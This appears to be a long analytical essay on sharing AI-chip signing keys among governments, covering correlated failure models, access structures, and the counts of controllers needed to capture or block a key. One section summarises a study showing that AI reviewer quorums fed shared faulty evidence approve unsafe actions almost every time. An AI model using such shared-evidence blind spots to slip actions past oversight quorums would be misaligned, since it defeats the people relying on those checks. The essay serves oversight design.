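If β = 20% and p = 5%, there is a 1% chance that all seven holders fail together, and otherwise each has a 4.04% chance of failing independently. Independent failures add only about 2 in a million to the chance of capture, so the total is 1.0%. That is some 1,700 times the chance if all failures were independent, even though four-fifths of each holder's risk is still independent of the others.

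**The beta-binomial model** spreads the correlation more evenly. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the beta-factor model has just two kinds of occasion, a rare one in which θ is 1 and an ordinary one in which it is 4.04%. The beta-binomial lets θ take any value between 0 and 1, following a curve called the beta distribution. In practice, it is easiest to go through the holders one at a time. If m of the s holders examined so far have fallen, the chance that the next one has fallen is

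(p(1 − ρ) + mρ) / (1 − ρ + sρ)

With p = 5% and ρ = 0.1, the first holder has a 5% chance of failing. If the first fails, the second has a 14.5% chance, and if both fail, the third has a 22.3% chance. Continuing in the same way, the fourth and fifth have chances of 28.8% and 34.2%. The chance that five particular holders all fail is the product of these five numbers, or 159 in a million. Counting every combination of five, six or seven holders, the chance of capture is 0.16%, about 260 times what it would be if holders failed independently.

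This was hard to foresee from the effective number. A fall from 7 to 4.4 sounds like the loss of two or three holders. But even replacing the group with four independent holders and a threshold of three, roughly the same proportion, gives a probability of only 0.048%, less than a third of the beta-binomial result. The effective number describes ordinary variation well, which is what statisticians mostly use it for, but it is less reliable for extreme events such as capture.

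### Equal correlation, different risk

The beta-factor example has a pairwise correlation of about 0.19. A beta-binomial model with the same correlation also has an effective number of 3.3, but the risks differ. In the table, every holder has a 5% chance of failing.

| Holders that must fall (of 7) | Independent, per million | Beta-factor, ρ = 0.19 | Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.19 | Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.1 |
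|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,760 | 12,000 | 37,900 | 23,900 |
| 4 | 194 | 10,100 | 16,000 | 6,700 |
| 5 | 6 | 10,000 | 6,010 | 1,570 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,790 | 273 |
| 7 | 0.0008 | 10,000 | 325 | 27 |

The row for five holders gives the chance of capturing a 5-of-7 key. At equal correlation, this chance is about 1.7 times as high under the beta-factor model as under the beta-binomial. If "falling" means being unable or unwilling to sign, the row for three holders gives the chance of blocking, which is three times as high under the beta-binomial as under the beta-factor model. The beta-factor model is therefore the more cautious choice for estimating capture, but not for estimating blocking.

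The models also imply different remedies. Raising the threshold from five to seven cuts the chance of capture by a factor of about 18 in the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.19, but does nothing against an event that captures all seven holders. Adding holders has the same limitation. With ρ = 0.1, expanding from 5-of-7 to 15-of-21 cuts the chance of capture from 0.16% to 0.01% in the beta-binomial model, but leaves it at 1% in the beta-factor model. Requiring more signatures works well when holders are somewhat alike, but is useless when they all rely on the same web page, as Bybit's signers did.

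Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together, and the arithmetic for key holders supports them. Suppose every holder has a 5% risk of failing and every pair has a correlation of 0.19. If at most four holders could fail at once, capture would be impossible. If either one holder or exactly five failed whenever any did, the chance of capture would be 2.4%. Both patterns are artificial, but they fit the same individual risk and correlation exactly. If the designers know only the individual risk, the chance of capture could be as high as 7%, which is worse than leaving the key with one owner.

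To help choose between the models, one can also ask the experts how likely it is that a third holder has failed, given that two have. At ρ = 0.19, the beta-factor model gives 87%, because two failures almost certainly mean that the shared cause has occurred. The beta-binomial model gives 36%. An expert who answers "nearly certain" has a particular shared cause in mind and should be able to name it.

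Most shared causes reach some holders and leave others alone, so neither model fits them well. Suppose that one supplier's product has a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes every holder who uses it, while the remaining holders are independent and each holder's total risk stays at 5%:

| Holders using the shared product | Capture of a 5-of-7 key, per million |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 1,430 |
| 3 | 144 |
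| 2 | 16 |

Each holder who switches to an unrelated product cuts the risk by a factor of seven to ten. This is a strong argument for limiting the number of holders per supplier, even to well below k. The table understates the risk if the holders who switch all move to the same second supplier.

### How much data it would take

The inputs to these formulas are mostly guesses. Engineers can estimate β for pumps and diesel generators from decades of maintenance records, but there are no comparable records for governments that hold shares of a key.

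Waiting for records to accumulate wouldn't help much. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. If the 5% is an annual risk and one group of holders watched for one year counts as one trial, confirming the independent estimate of 6 in a million with the same confidence would take more than 750,000 group-years without a capture. Even a large common-cause risk is easy to miss. If all seven holders had a 1% chance of falling together each year, there would still be a 37% chance that it never happened to any of ten similar groups in ten years.

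Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. Here, the 6 in a million chance of capture would double if just one part in 8,300 of each holder's 5% risk came from something that compromised all seven together. Nobody could know a government's weaknesses precisely enough to rule that out.

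The models are more reliable for comparing groups than for estimating the absolute risk. If the shared product in the last table had a 0.1% chance of a flaw instead of 1%, every figure would be lower, but moving from five users to four would still cut the risk nearly sevenfold. A designer can therefore be badly wrong about the size of a common cause and still be right that fewer holders should be exposed to it. But an official who promises a parliament that the chance of capture is 6 in a million needs the figure itself to be accurate.

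### An adversary who picks the worst case

Eckhardt and Lee's formula averages over inputs that arrive at random, as radar echoes roughly do. An adversary would look for the input with the highest θ and use it every time. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, eight programs failed together on only two inputs in a million, which an ordinary user might never encounter. But if designers had picked three of the 27 programs at random to vote, there would have been a 20% chance that at least two were among the eight that failed on one of those inputs. An attacker who knew that input could have defeated a group with two of those programs every time.

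For a deliberate attack, the estimate should therefore use the most dangerous attacker's chance of success instead of the average over attackers. In the example of the two blocs, seven holders from one bloc had an average risk of capture of 53 in a million, but their own leader's chance of capturing them was 106 in a million. With four holders from one bloc and three from the other, the better-placed leader's chance was 2.8 in a million. By this measure, the mixed group is about 38 times as safe as the single-bloc group, compared with 32 times when using the average, because neither leader has enough friendly holders to sign.

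Sheikh, Shoker and Esteves-Veríssimo (2023) warn in *System on Chip Rejuvenation in the Wake of Persistent Attacks* that an attacker with enough time can compromise more components than a fault-tolerant system allows for. They propose replacing processor cores at random intervals with cores of a different design, so that knowledge of the old design is no longer useful, but they left testing to later work. Key holders could rotate their security modules among several makes for the same reason, though every rotation would give suppliers and technicians another chance to interfere.

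The probabilities also depend on what the adversary expects to gain. A flaw in a popular security module might have a 1% chance of being discovered while the module protects company payrolls. If five governments start using that module to guard a key that can switch off a rival's data centres, finding the flaw becomes worth years of an intelligence agency's work, and the 1% estimate no longer applies. The agency would compare the possible ways to obtain five signatures and fund the cheapest. Designers can look for that route in advance, without estimating any probabilities, by tracing who or what can reach several holders at once.

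## Counting the fewest controllers behind a quorum

Identifying which groups of key holders could be compromised together is often easier than estimating how likely that is. Cryptographers and computer scientists have studied such groups since the 1980s, and their results show when a signing rule can protect a key and when none can.

### Rules other than k of n

An access structure is the full list of groups allowed to use a key. For a 5-of-7 rule, it contains every group of five, six or seven holders, 29 groups in all. A different list could allow any five holders who come from at least three alliances.

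In 1987 Ito, Saito and Nishizeki showed that a dealer can split a secret to fit any such list, provided that adding members to a permitted group never removes its permission. This condition rules out very little, because if A and B could sign but A, B and C could not, A and B would leave C out.

The dealer can split the secret separately for each of the smallest permitted groups. Suppose the secret is 7, arithmetic is again modulo 11, and A may recover the secret either with B or with C and D. For the first group, the dealer gives A the number 4 and B the number 3, which add up to 7. For the second, the dealer gives A the number 9, C the number 5 and D the number 4, which add up to 18, or 7 modulo 11. If the dealer chose the numbers at random, B, C and D together learn nothing about the secret, because they lack A's number for each sum.

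For a 5-of-7 rule, this method would require each holder to store 15 numbers, compared with one in Shamir's scheme. A device that checks separate signatures doesn't need to split a secret, so the flexHEG update program could compare the signers with a list of permitted groups.

### When no rule is safe

Designers can also list the corruptible groups, meaning those that a single adversary might control. Cryptographers call this list an adversary structure. Hirt warns in *Compact Adversary Structures* (2016) that natural lists can grow exponentially with the number of parties, but seven holders can form only 127 groups.

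Ideally, no corruptible group could sign alone or stop the others from signing. This is impossible if two corruptible groups, X and Y, together include every holder. If everyone in X refuses to sign, the only holders left are in Y, so Y must be able to sign alone. But then an adversary who controls Y can capture the key.

If no two corruptible groups together include all the holders, a suitable rule exists. It lets a group sign if the group contains everyone outside some corruptible group. Whichever corruptible group is missing, the remaining holders can then still sign. No corruptible group can sign alone, because if it contained everyone outside another corruptible group, the two would together include all the holders.

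*Player Simulation and General Adversary Structures in Perfect Multiparty Computation* (Hirt and Maurer, 2000) proves that the same condition applies to a harder task, multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. They can do this with perfect security if and only if no two corruptible groups together cover all the parties. This result assumes that corrupt parties follow the instructions and only pool what they see. If they may also cheat, perfect security requires that no three corruptible groups cover all the parties. *Span Programs and General Secure Multi-Party Computation* shows that the two-group condition is enough even against cheating if security may rest on cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

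The three-group condition also matters when holders must avoid signing conflicting chip updates. Suppose that corruptible groups X, Y and Z together include every holder. The holders outside X must be able to sign in case X refuses, and so must the holders outside Y. Anyone who belongs to both of these signing groups is outside X and Y, and so is in Z. An adversary who controls Z could get the first group to sign one update and the second to sign a conflicting one, even though each honest holder signs only one. With a 5-of-7 rule, any two groups of five share at least three holders, so two corrupt holders are too few to do this.

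*Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) gives the three-group condition for computers that must stay consistent while some of them misbehave, and *Symmetry all the way down* (2026) still uses it.

A system designed around a list of which computers may fail together can tolerate more failures than one designed around a limit on how many may fail. *Consensus Beyond Thresholds* (2020) describes a system of 16 computers, one for each combination of four locations and four operating systems. It tolerates the loss of one whole location and one whole operating system at the same time, seven computers in total. The three-group condition holds because three such losses could remove at most three locations and three operating systems, leaving at least one computer. If designers knew only how many computers might fail, they could allow for no more than five, because three groups of six could cover all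 16.

### Cores and survivor sets

In *Synchronous Consensus for Dependent Process Failures*, Junqueira and Marzullo define a core as a group of computers so unlikely to all fail at once that designers can ignore the possibility. A core is minimal, so removing any member would lose this assurance. A survivor set is a minimal group that includes at least one member of every core. As long as no core fails entirely, all the members of at least one survivor set keep working.

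The first example has six computers. Two are robust and sit in different places under different managers. The other four share one room and one manager, and are assumed to fail together. Each core consists of the two robust computers and any one of the four. The survivor sets are each robust computer on its own and the four in the room together.

This description can reduce the number of message rounds or computers needed to reach agreement. As many as five of the six computers might fail, so a method that considers only the number of failures needs at least five rounds in the worst case. Junqueira and Marzullo's method relies on one core and needs three. In another example, five computers can reach agreement even when two of them may send false messages, because only certain pairs can fail together. If any two could fail together, agreement would require seven computers.

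The same ideas apply to keys. A signing rule resists capture if every group it allows to sign contains a core, because at least one member of the group will then be honest. It resists blocking if every survivor set can sign. A rule can do both only if every survivor set contains a core. The six computers fail this test because one robust computer is a survivor set but not a core. No signing rule could protect them against both capture and blocking, however good they are at reaching agreement after a crash.

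This approach still relies on probability, because someone has to decide which joint failures are too unlikely to matter. Junqueira and Marzullo's formal definition uses a target level of reliability, but they say designers can also identify cores directly from other knowledge, such as who manages which computers.

In *A Complete Characterization of Tolerable Adversary Structures for Secure Point-to-Point Transmissions*, Desmedt, Wang and Burmester (2005) suggest giving computers that tend to fail together the same colour. They define an adversary who can choose up to a given number of colours and corrupt every computer of those colours. They had in mind attacks such as the ILOVEYOU virus, which spread only to Windows machines. An attacker with one Windows flaw might thus control a thousand computers that all share one colour.

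### The capture number and the blocking number

For a group of key holders, it is useful to ask how few colours an adversary would need. In practice each holder has several colours, because it has a vendor, an alliance, an operator and sources of information. The count takes five steps:

1. List the n holders and the number of signatures required, k.
2. List the common controllers, meaning anything whose compromise or command reaches several holders at once.
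3. Record which holders each controller reaches. If one controller can direct another, it also reaches all of that controller's holders.
4. Find the smallest collection of common controllers and single holders that together reach k holders. Its size is the capture number.
5. Find the smallest collection that reaches n − k + 1 holders. Its size is the blocking number.

Steps 4 and 5 may need different records, because some controllers can stop a holder from signing but can't make it sign. American border officials could keep ICANN's crypto officers away from a ceremony, for example, but couldn't activate the security module themselves.

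Suppose that six holders use a 5-of-6 rule. They buy from three vendors, and three of them belong to an alliance called North:

| Holder | Vendor | Bloc |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | North |
| B | 2 | North |
| C | 2 | North |
| D | 3 | None |
| E | 3 | None |
| F | 1 | None |

The vendor map alone gives a capture number of 3, because each vendor reaches two holders. The bloc map alone also gives 3, because an adversary would need North and two of the unaligned holders. But North and vendor 3 together reach A, B, C, D and E, so the true capture number is 2. A procurement office checking only vendors and a foreign ministry checking only blocs could each correctly report 3 from its own map and miss this pair.

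If C and D exchange devices, then vendor 2 supplies B and D, and vendor 3 supplies C and E. Each vendor now supplies one member of North and one unaligned holder. North and any one vendor together reach only four holders, as do any two vendors, so the capture number rises to 3. The members, alliances and vendors are the same as before, but the group is safer because allied holders no longer share a supplier.

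The blocking number is 1 in both arrangements, because blocking a 5-of-6 key takes only two holders, and North or any vendor reaches at least two.

A different access structure can do better, even if no devices are exchanged. In the original arrangement, no two common controllers together reach all six holders, so there must be a rule under which no common controller can capture or block the key alone. One such rule allows any group to sign if it includes D, E and F; B, C, D and E; or A, B, C and F. The capture number remains 2, while the blocking number rises from 1 to 2. No k-of-6 rule can do this, because North's three members could capture the key if k were 3 or less and block it if k were 4 or more. However, North's members might reject the new rule because D, E and F could act without them.

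#### A simple bound

If no controller reaches more than m holders, capture requires at least k/m controllers, rounded up. This is because s controllers reach at most s × m holders, and fewer if their holders overlap. They can reach k holders only if s × m is at least k, which means s is at least k/m. By the same argument, blocking requires at least (n − k + 1)/m controllers, rounded up.

For a 5-of-7 key, a limit of two holders per controller guarantees a capture number of at least 3 and a blocking number of at least 2. Designers can set this limit before they choose any holders, but it has to cover every kind of controller. In the six-holder example, North controls three holders, so m is 3 and the bound guarantees a capture number of only 2. The first arrangement has a capture number of exactly 2, and the second has a higher one.

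Finding the exact number is hard for large groups because it involves set cover, a problem for which no known method is fast in every case. But with seven holders and 20 common controllers, there are only 351 pairs and 2,925 trios, which a computer can check instantly.

Checking every combination of controllers is safer than starting with the one that reaches the most holders. Suppose an adversary has to reach all six holders. Controller P reaches A, B, C and D, controller Q reaches A, B and E, and controller R reaches C, D and F. Anyone who starts with P will need all three controllers, even though Q and R together reach all six holders.

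### AI reviewers who share their evidence

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, September 2026) defines a similar count for AI reviewers that vote on risky actions, such as deleting a copy of a database. The count is the smallest number of underlying faults that could reach enough reviewers to approve an action. These faults are mostly in shared evidence, but each reviewer's own possible mistake also counts as one. If approval requires three of five reviewers, and three read the same outdated monitoring data, the count is 1.

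The count depends on how far back designers trace the reviewers' evidence. If two reviewers use different data services that query the same database, one fault in that database is enough to mislead both. Designers who trace the evidence only as far as the services would count two separate faults.

He and Yu prove the same bound of k/m and show that a group can grow without limit while its count stays at 1. They also prove that adding reviewers without raising the threshold never increases the count, because any faults that reached enough reviewers before still do. So expanding a key from 5-of-7 to 5-of-9 can't increase its capture number, as long as the existing links remain.

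They then simulated groups of three reviewers. The table shows how often a group approved an unsafe action after a fault in the evidence:

| Reviewers | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, shared evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, shared evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.11% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.06% |

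These tests used no AI models. The program assigned each simulated reviewer a probability of approving the unsafe action once the fault had reached it. In one set of runs, that probability was 94%. The chance that at least two of three reviewers would approve was therefore 3 × 0.94² × 0.06 + 0.94³, or 99.0%, so a majority of three was more likely to approve the unsafe action here than one reviewer. The simulation produced 99.6%, which confirms that the program follows the arithmetic but is not evidence of how real models behave.

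The small benefit from using different models also follows from the set-up. The comparison included faults in evidence and in individual reviewers, but not faults shared by every copy of a model. If a model had such a fault, giving three copies separate evidence wouldn't protect them from it. He and Yu designed 120 tasks for testing real models but reported no results from them.

Separate evidence also made split votes more common in the simulation, and a split vote can alert people to a false source. When two of three reviewers had to approve, reviewers who used the same model disagreed in 90.8% of cases with separate evidence, compared with 25.8% with shared evidence. If Bybit's signers had viewed the transaction on separate pages, they might have noticed that the two versions differed.

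### Loose allies and missing links

The capture number is the same whether a controller owns its signers or can only pressure them, so it can make a loose alliance look as dangerous as a company that owns them. Sky Mavis could sign with its four Ronin validators whenever it liked, but the United States could only press the UK to exclude Huawei, and the UK at first refused.

One remedy is to report two counts, which is more honest than picking one. The first includes only controllers that can obtain a signature without the holder's consent, and the second adds those that must persuade the holder. In the original six-holder example, if North's leader can only persuade, the first count is 3 and the second is 2.

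A second remedy is to assign a cost to corrupting each party. Garay, Johnson and colleagues propose a model in which an adversary must spend resources to corrupt each party, since some are harder to corrupt than others. Suppose that winning over all of North costs 9 units, compromising a vendor costs 2 and corrupting a single holder costs 3. North and vendor 3 are still the smallest collection that captures the key, but corrupting them costs 11 units. Corrupting all three vendors costs 6, so a sensible adversary would choose the vendors. These costs would be guesses, like the probabilities in the earlier models.

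The count also doesn't show how many groups of controllers can capture the key. After C and D exchange devices, no pair can capture it, but 19 trios can. Protecting one vendor especially well would stop only some of those trios.

Missing links are a more serious problem. A list of Ronin's owners would have shown Sky Mavis with four of the nine validators, which gives a capture number of 2. The forgotten permission reduced it to 1. Discovering another link can lower the number but never raise it, so a capture number of 1 is reliable if the listed link is real, while a 3 may be too high because some links haven't been found.

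He and Yu recommend treating unknown dependencies as shared. For key holders, this would mean assuming that all those who refuse to name their supplier use the same one. If D, E and F kept their suppliers secret after the exchange of devices, the capture number would fall from 3 back to 2, because North and the unknown supplier could together reach all six holders. The rule would give holders a reason to disclose their suppliers, but it covers only the dependencies that somebody thinks to ask about. Drift's council members, for example, could have named every device and program they used without mentioning the friendly traders they had met at a conference.

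## Choosing AI chip key holders: a worked example

Suppose that seven governments are about to share a signing key for AI chips under a 5-of-7 rule, so capture takes five of them and blocking takes three. The two groups compared here are hypothetical:

- **The allied set:** the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, India and China.
- **The mixed set:** the United States, the United Kingdom, China, India, Brazil, Switzerland and Singapore.

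On paper, no member of either group could sign or block alone. The capture and blocking numbers depend on who acts together:

| Group | Assumption | Capture number | Blocking number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied set | Nobody acts together | 5 | 3 |
| Allied set | The four Five Eyes members act as one | 2 | 1 |
| Allied set | Japan joins them | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed set | Nobody acts together | 5 | 3 |
| Mixed set | The US and UK act as one | 4 | 2 |
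| Mixed set | China, India and Brazil also act as one | 2 | 1 |
| Mixed set | Two vendors supply the hardware security modules (HSMs), one to four holders and one to three | 2 | 1 |
| Mixed set | One supplier's chip is in all seven HSMs | 1 | 1 |

The Five Eyes members of the allied set need only one more signature, and the obvious source is Japan, which the United States has a treaty obligation to defend. The five allies could then rewrite the rules for every chip over the objections of India and China. Their record suggests they wouldn't agree to every such request, but China would have to decide whether to join before it knew what the allies would ask for, and would presumably plan for the worst.

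It is much less certain who in the mixed set would act together. China, India and Brazil all belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies with no mutual defence commitment, and Chinese and Indian soldiers killed one another in a border clash in 2020. A test based only on defence treaties would group Brazil with the United States, since both are parties to the Rio Treaty of 1947. Switzerland is neutral, but its intelligence service secretly exploited Crypto AG's flaws with American consent.

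The capture number describes an outsider who starts with no shares, but a member starts with its own share and those of its bloc. If the four Five Eyes members acted together, the United States would need to win over one more government. If China could count on India and Brazil, it would need two more, probably Switzerland and Singapore.

The vendor rows apply even if no two governments cooperate. A flaw in the larger vendor's product exposes four key holders, so an attacker needs only one more.

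### Changing who has to sign

The next table applies four remedies to the mixed set. It assumes that the US and UK act as one bloc and the BRICS members as another. Each bloc, and each state outside a bloc, has a 5% chance of falling to an adversary and a separate 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign. The last column gives the chance of blocking if all the governments act separately.

| Rule | Capture number | Blocking number | Capture, per million | Blocking, per million | Blocking if all act separately, per million |
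|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 7, unchanged | 2 | 1 | 2,620 | 54,600 | 3,760 |
| Ireland replaces Brazil | 3 | 2 | 368 | 16,200 | 3,760 |
| One vote per bloc, 3 of 4 votes needed | 3 | 2 | 481 | 14,000 | 13,000 |
| Five signatures, including one from each camp | 3 | 1 | 244 | 99,800 | 7,630 |
| 6 of 7 | 3 | 1 | 244 | 99,800 | 44,400 |

Replacing Brazil with Ireland, which belongs to no military alliance, limits each bloc to two seats. This cap works well, but somebody has to decide which states form a bloc. Apple avoided that decision by considering only legal jurisdictions.

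Giving a bloc one collective vote avoids expelling any of its members. Aarne and Petrie suggest this for smaller states, and it could apply to large ones too. In the table, the US and UK share one vote and must both agree to cast it, any two BRICS members can cast the BRICS vote, and Switzerland and Singapore have one vote each. The threshold of two inside each bloc stops a thief with one member's share from casting the bloc's vote.

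Collective votes do more harm if the designers were wrong about the blocs. Switzerland, Singapore and any two BRICS members could then capture the key, so capture would take four holders instead of five. The allied set would fare worse, because its five allies would share one vote while India and China would have one each. Under a 2-of-3 rule, India and China could outvote all five allies. Under a 3-of-3 rule, each voter would have a veto. The United States would probably also object to an internal ballot in which its allies could outvote it.

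Requiring a signature from each camp (the US and UK, the three BRICS members, and neutral Switzerland and Singapore) excludes only two of the 29 groups that can sign under a plain 5-of-7 rule. One lacks the US and UK, and the other lacks Switzerland and Singapore. Excluding the second group stops the two blocs from signing without a neutral state. If the blocs are real, the requirement protects as well as raising the threshold to six would. If they aren't, it is only about a sixth as likely as the higher threshold to block signing.

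In the allied set, requiring a signature from India or China excludes only one group, the five allies on their own, and raises the capture number from 1 to 2.

The drawback is that it gives small camps power. Switzerland and Singapore could together block every update, and anyone trying to capture the key would focus on bribing or threatening one of them.

### Different hardware

None of these voting rules helps if one flaw exposes all seven HSMs. A cap of two holders per vendor requires at least four vendors, and the cap has to apply to the suppliers of the secure chips and code libraries inside the HSMs as well as to the HSM vendors.

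Rival governments could instead review one open design together. Aarne and Petrie name OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project, as a possible starting point for AI chips, and want the partners to justify each design choice to one another. Each government could then have its own factory build the HSM, which would remove the shared manufacturer but not any design flaw the reviewers missed.

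Key holders could also check devices by taking some apart. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one finished AI device in a thousand, which gives a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Key holders need far fewer HSMs, so they would have to give up a larger proportion of them. If a supplier rigged ten devices in a batch of 70 and the holders opened 20 at random, they would have a 97% chance of opening a rigged one, though they might not recognise the flaw.

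Petrie also proposes that some security blocks on each AI chip use a different signature algorithm from the rest. Each holder could keep its keys for the two algorithms in HSMs from different makers. A flaw like ROCA in one maker's HSMs would then give an attacker only part of what a full licence requires. But if either device failed, the holder could be unable to issue a full licence.

### Renewing the shares

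Periodic renewal, or resharing, protects against thieves who collect shares one at a time. *Proactive secret sharing*, a 1995 paper by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, described an efficient method. For seven independent holders who each face a 5% annual risk, yearly renewal cuts the chance of capture over ten years from nearly 10% to about 60 in a million.

It does nothing about the five allies in the allied set, who would receive new shares like everyone else.

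Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, suggest that renewing key shares could have made the Ronin and Multichain thefts harder. This is doubtful, because the new shares would have gone to the same company's systems and the same cloud account.

Their design does solve another problem, which is how to renew keys when each signature must also identify its signers. With separate keys for each holder, as in the flexHEG update program, a holder can't replace a stolen key without changing the public key that chips trust. Boneh and colleagues therefore use two levels of keys:

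1. All the holders jointly control a top key, whose public half never changes. They renew its shares at the start of each period.
2. They also create fresh signing keys for the period and use the top key to certify them.
3. To approve a message, k holders sign with the period's keys and attach the certificate. A chip would check both.

Every holder must take part in each renewal, so any one of them can prevent it. Anyone who obtains five holders' keys from the same period can keep signing forever, because the check ignores which period the keys came from. A chip with a reliable clock could reject expired certificates, but then one government could lock every chip by refusing to renew, restoring the single-holder veto that a 5-of-7 rule avoids.

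### Signatures that name the signers

An ordinary threshold signature doesn't show who signed. Adding a list of names to the message doesn't solve this, because five holders could sign the update and list five others. Accountable threshold signatures prevent such framing, so everyone can see whose keys approved an update.

Governments might not want that much openness, since an angry neighbour could use a public list of signers to decide whom to punish. Boneh and Komlo's *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* offers a compromise in which the public can check that a signature is valid, but only someone with a secret tracing key can see who made it. Several parties could share the tracing key, but they should not be the same seven governments under the same rule, because the five that had misused the signing key could decline to trace themselves.

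Identification makes misuse riskier but not impossible. It would matter most to a government that feared its own voters or courts. It also shows only which key was used, so a government could claim that somebody had stolen its share or that, like Bybit's signers, it had thought it was approving something else.

Holders could also sell their shares. Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* that k holders of a decryption key can sell a working copy that reveals nothing about who sold it. Their *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024) addresses the related problem of holders selling shares of a secret. If investigators find a device that reconstructs the secret from sold shares, they can trace it to at least one seller by feeding it inputs and watching the results, without opening it.

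Farràs and Guiot (2025) and *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) both extended the method beyond k-of-n rules, so it could suit shares under a rule that requires someone from each camp. It would still be useless if the buyer were an intelligence agency that never let the device out of its building.

Similar methods can expose holders who block a signature. In *LaTSEC* (2026), a failed attempt to sign produces a list of the parties responsible, so a government couldn't secretly spoil a signature while pretending to cooperate. But the definition assumes a trusted dealer who creates everyone's shares, and seven rival governments would struggle to agree on a dealer.

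### Reviewing and replacing holders

Because loyalties change, holders need a scheduled review, perhaps every year, and an extra one whenever a member signs a defence treaty or two vendors merge. Acting on the result is harder because whoever can change the list of holders can eventually capture the key. The replacement rule therefore needs its own capture number. If any four of the other six could replace a holder, the Five Eyes members in the allied set could swap China for a friendlier state and get the five signatures they need.

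Seats could instead expire unless five holders voted to renew them. An allied group of three could then no longer keep its seats by blocking removal, but any three holders could force out a fourth by refusing to renew its seat.

Petrie's separate keys make it possible to choose a new group of key holders for each batch of chips. This is easier than replacing members of an existing group because nobody has to vote anyone out, but the old group still holds the keys to the old chips.

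Governments would also learn to pass the review. If independent voting at the UN earned a seat, a state could vote against its ally on resolutions that neither cared about. A major power could present a quietly friendly country as neutral. Refusals that harm the country making them are better evidence. New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships is hard to dismiss as a show because it damaged the country's alliance with the United States. But the ban is little evidence of how New Zealand would answer a request from the American signals intelligence agency, because the two kept cooperating.

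### Weak and hostile holders

A more diverse group may include states that guard their key shares badly. Criminals disabled computers across Ireland's public health service in 2021, though a similar attack hit British hospitals in 2017.

Suppose that Ireland has a 30% chance of losing control of its share, six times the chance for any other key holder. If the BRICS members act together, replacing Brazil with Ireland still cuts the chance of capture from 2,620 to about 990 in a million. If they act separately, the replacement raises it from 58 to 229 in a million. The replacement therefore lowers the overall risk if designers think China, India and Brazil are more than about 10% likely to act together.

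China is useful in either set because it is very unlikely to help the United States capture the key. But its hostility creates a different problem. China would see every proposed update early enough to study it for weaknesses, and it could demand concessions in return for its signature. A hostile holder belongs in the group only if the others can sign without it and the proposals contain nothing that would help it attack the chips.

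### How cryptographers lost an election

Raising the threshold makes it more likely that an accident will make the key unusable. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an election for three directors and four officers (IACR, 2025). Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result, and the system required all three parts so that no two trustees could read individual votes.

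One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his key. Nobody could recover the result, so the association cancelled the election and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December (Turner, 2025, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*). Yung co-invented share renewal, so expertise evidently does little to prevent the loss of a key.

The association switched to a 2-of-3 rule and promised clearer written procedures for trustees. Michel Abdalla, its president, replaced Yung as trustee, although his own post was among those up for election. Nothing suggests this caused any problem, but a group that needs a new holder quickly is likely to choose somebody close at hand.

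A reader of Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) asked whether the new rule would let two trustees collude. It would. Another reader proposed a 3-of-5 rule. If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing the key and a separate 1% chance of being corrupt, the three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Nobody can decrypt, per million | Corrupt trustees can decrypt, per million |
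|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29,700 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 298 | 298 |
| 3 of 5 | 10 | 10 |

The 3-of-5 rule still prevents any two trustees from colluding successfully, and it works even if two keys are lost. It requires only two more trustees.

According to *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), the association had used the same voting system every year since 2010. If there were always three trustees, one key in 48 was lost, or about 2%. One case is weak evidence, but at that rate a 7-of-7 chip key would have a 13% chance of becoming unusable each year, compared with 0.03% for a 5-of-7 key. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, which would make a loss much less likely but give thieves more places to look.

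Deliberate vetoes need a different remedy, such as lowering the mixed set's threshold from five to four. This raises the blocking number from 1 to 2 and leaves the capture number at 2. Under the earlier assumptions, the chance of blocking falls from 54,600 to 7,250 in a million, but the chance of capture nearly triples, also to 7,250 in a million. The lower threshold is better if chips lock when nobody signs, but worse if a captor could use the key to disable a rival's chips.

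Aarne and Petrie also suggest limiting the veto to chips used for AI research and development. Chips that run finished models would continue under the fallback rules, so a hospital's AI system would keep working while governments argued over the next training run.

### Evidence to demand from a candidate

A candidate for a seat should have to provide evidence about its loyalties, its equipment and who can use its share. Recovery arrangements deserve as much attention as everyday signing. *SoK* (2026), a survey of key recovery for digital assets, warns that collusion or coercion can defeat a rule that requires two officers. It also lists backups and the software that enforces signing policies among the things an attacker can exploit.

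| Evidence | What it could reveal | If the candidate doesn't provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, intelligence and cryptographic agreements, shown privately to an inspector if secret | Membership of a bloc | Count the state in every bloc it might belong to |
| Cases in which it refused an ally at some cost, for each type of request | Dependence on one ally | Assume that it signs whatever its closest ally asks |
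| Laws that let anyone order its staff to sign, and whether such an order can stay secret | Control by a court, ministry or foreign company | Add each plausible source of orders as a controller |
| Makers and owners of its HSM, secure chips and code libraries | A shared supplier | Assume that all holders who won't say use the same supplier |
| A list of everyone who can log in or sign on its behalf, and a drill that suspends one administrator | A shared operator | Leave the seat empty |
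| The software and advisers it will use to judge requests | A shared source of information | Pay for a second review by experts from a rival camp |
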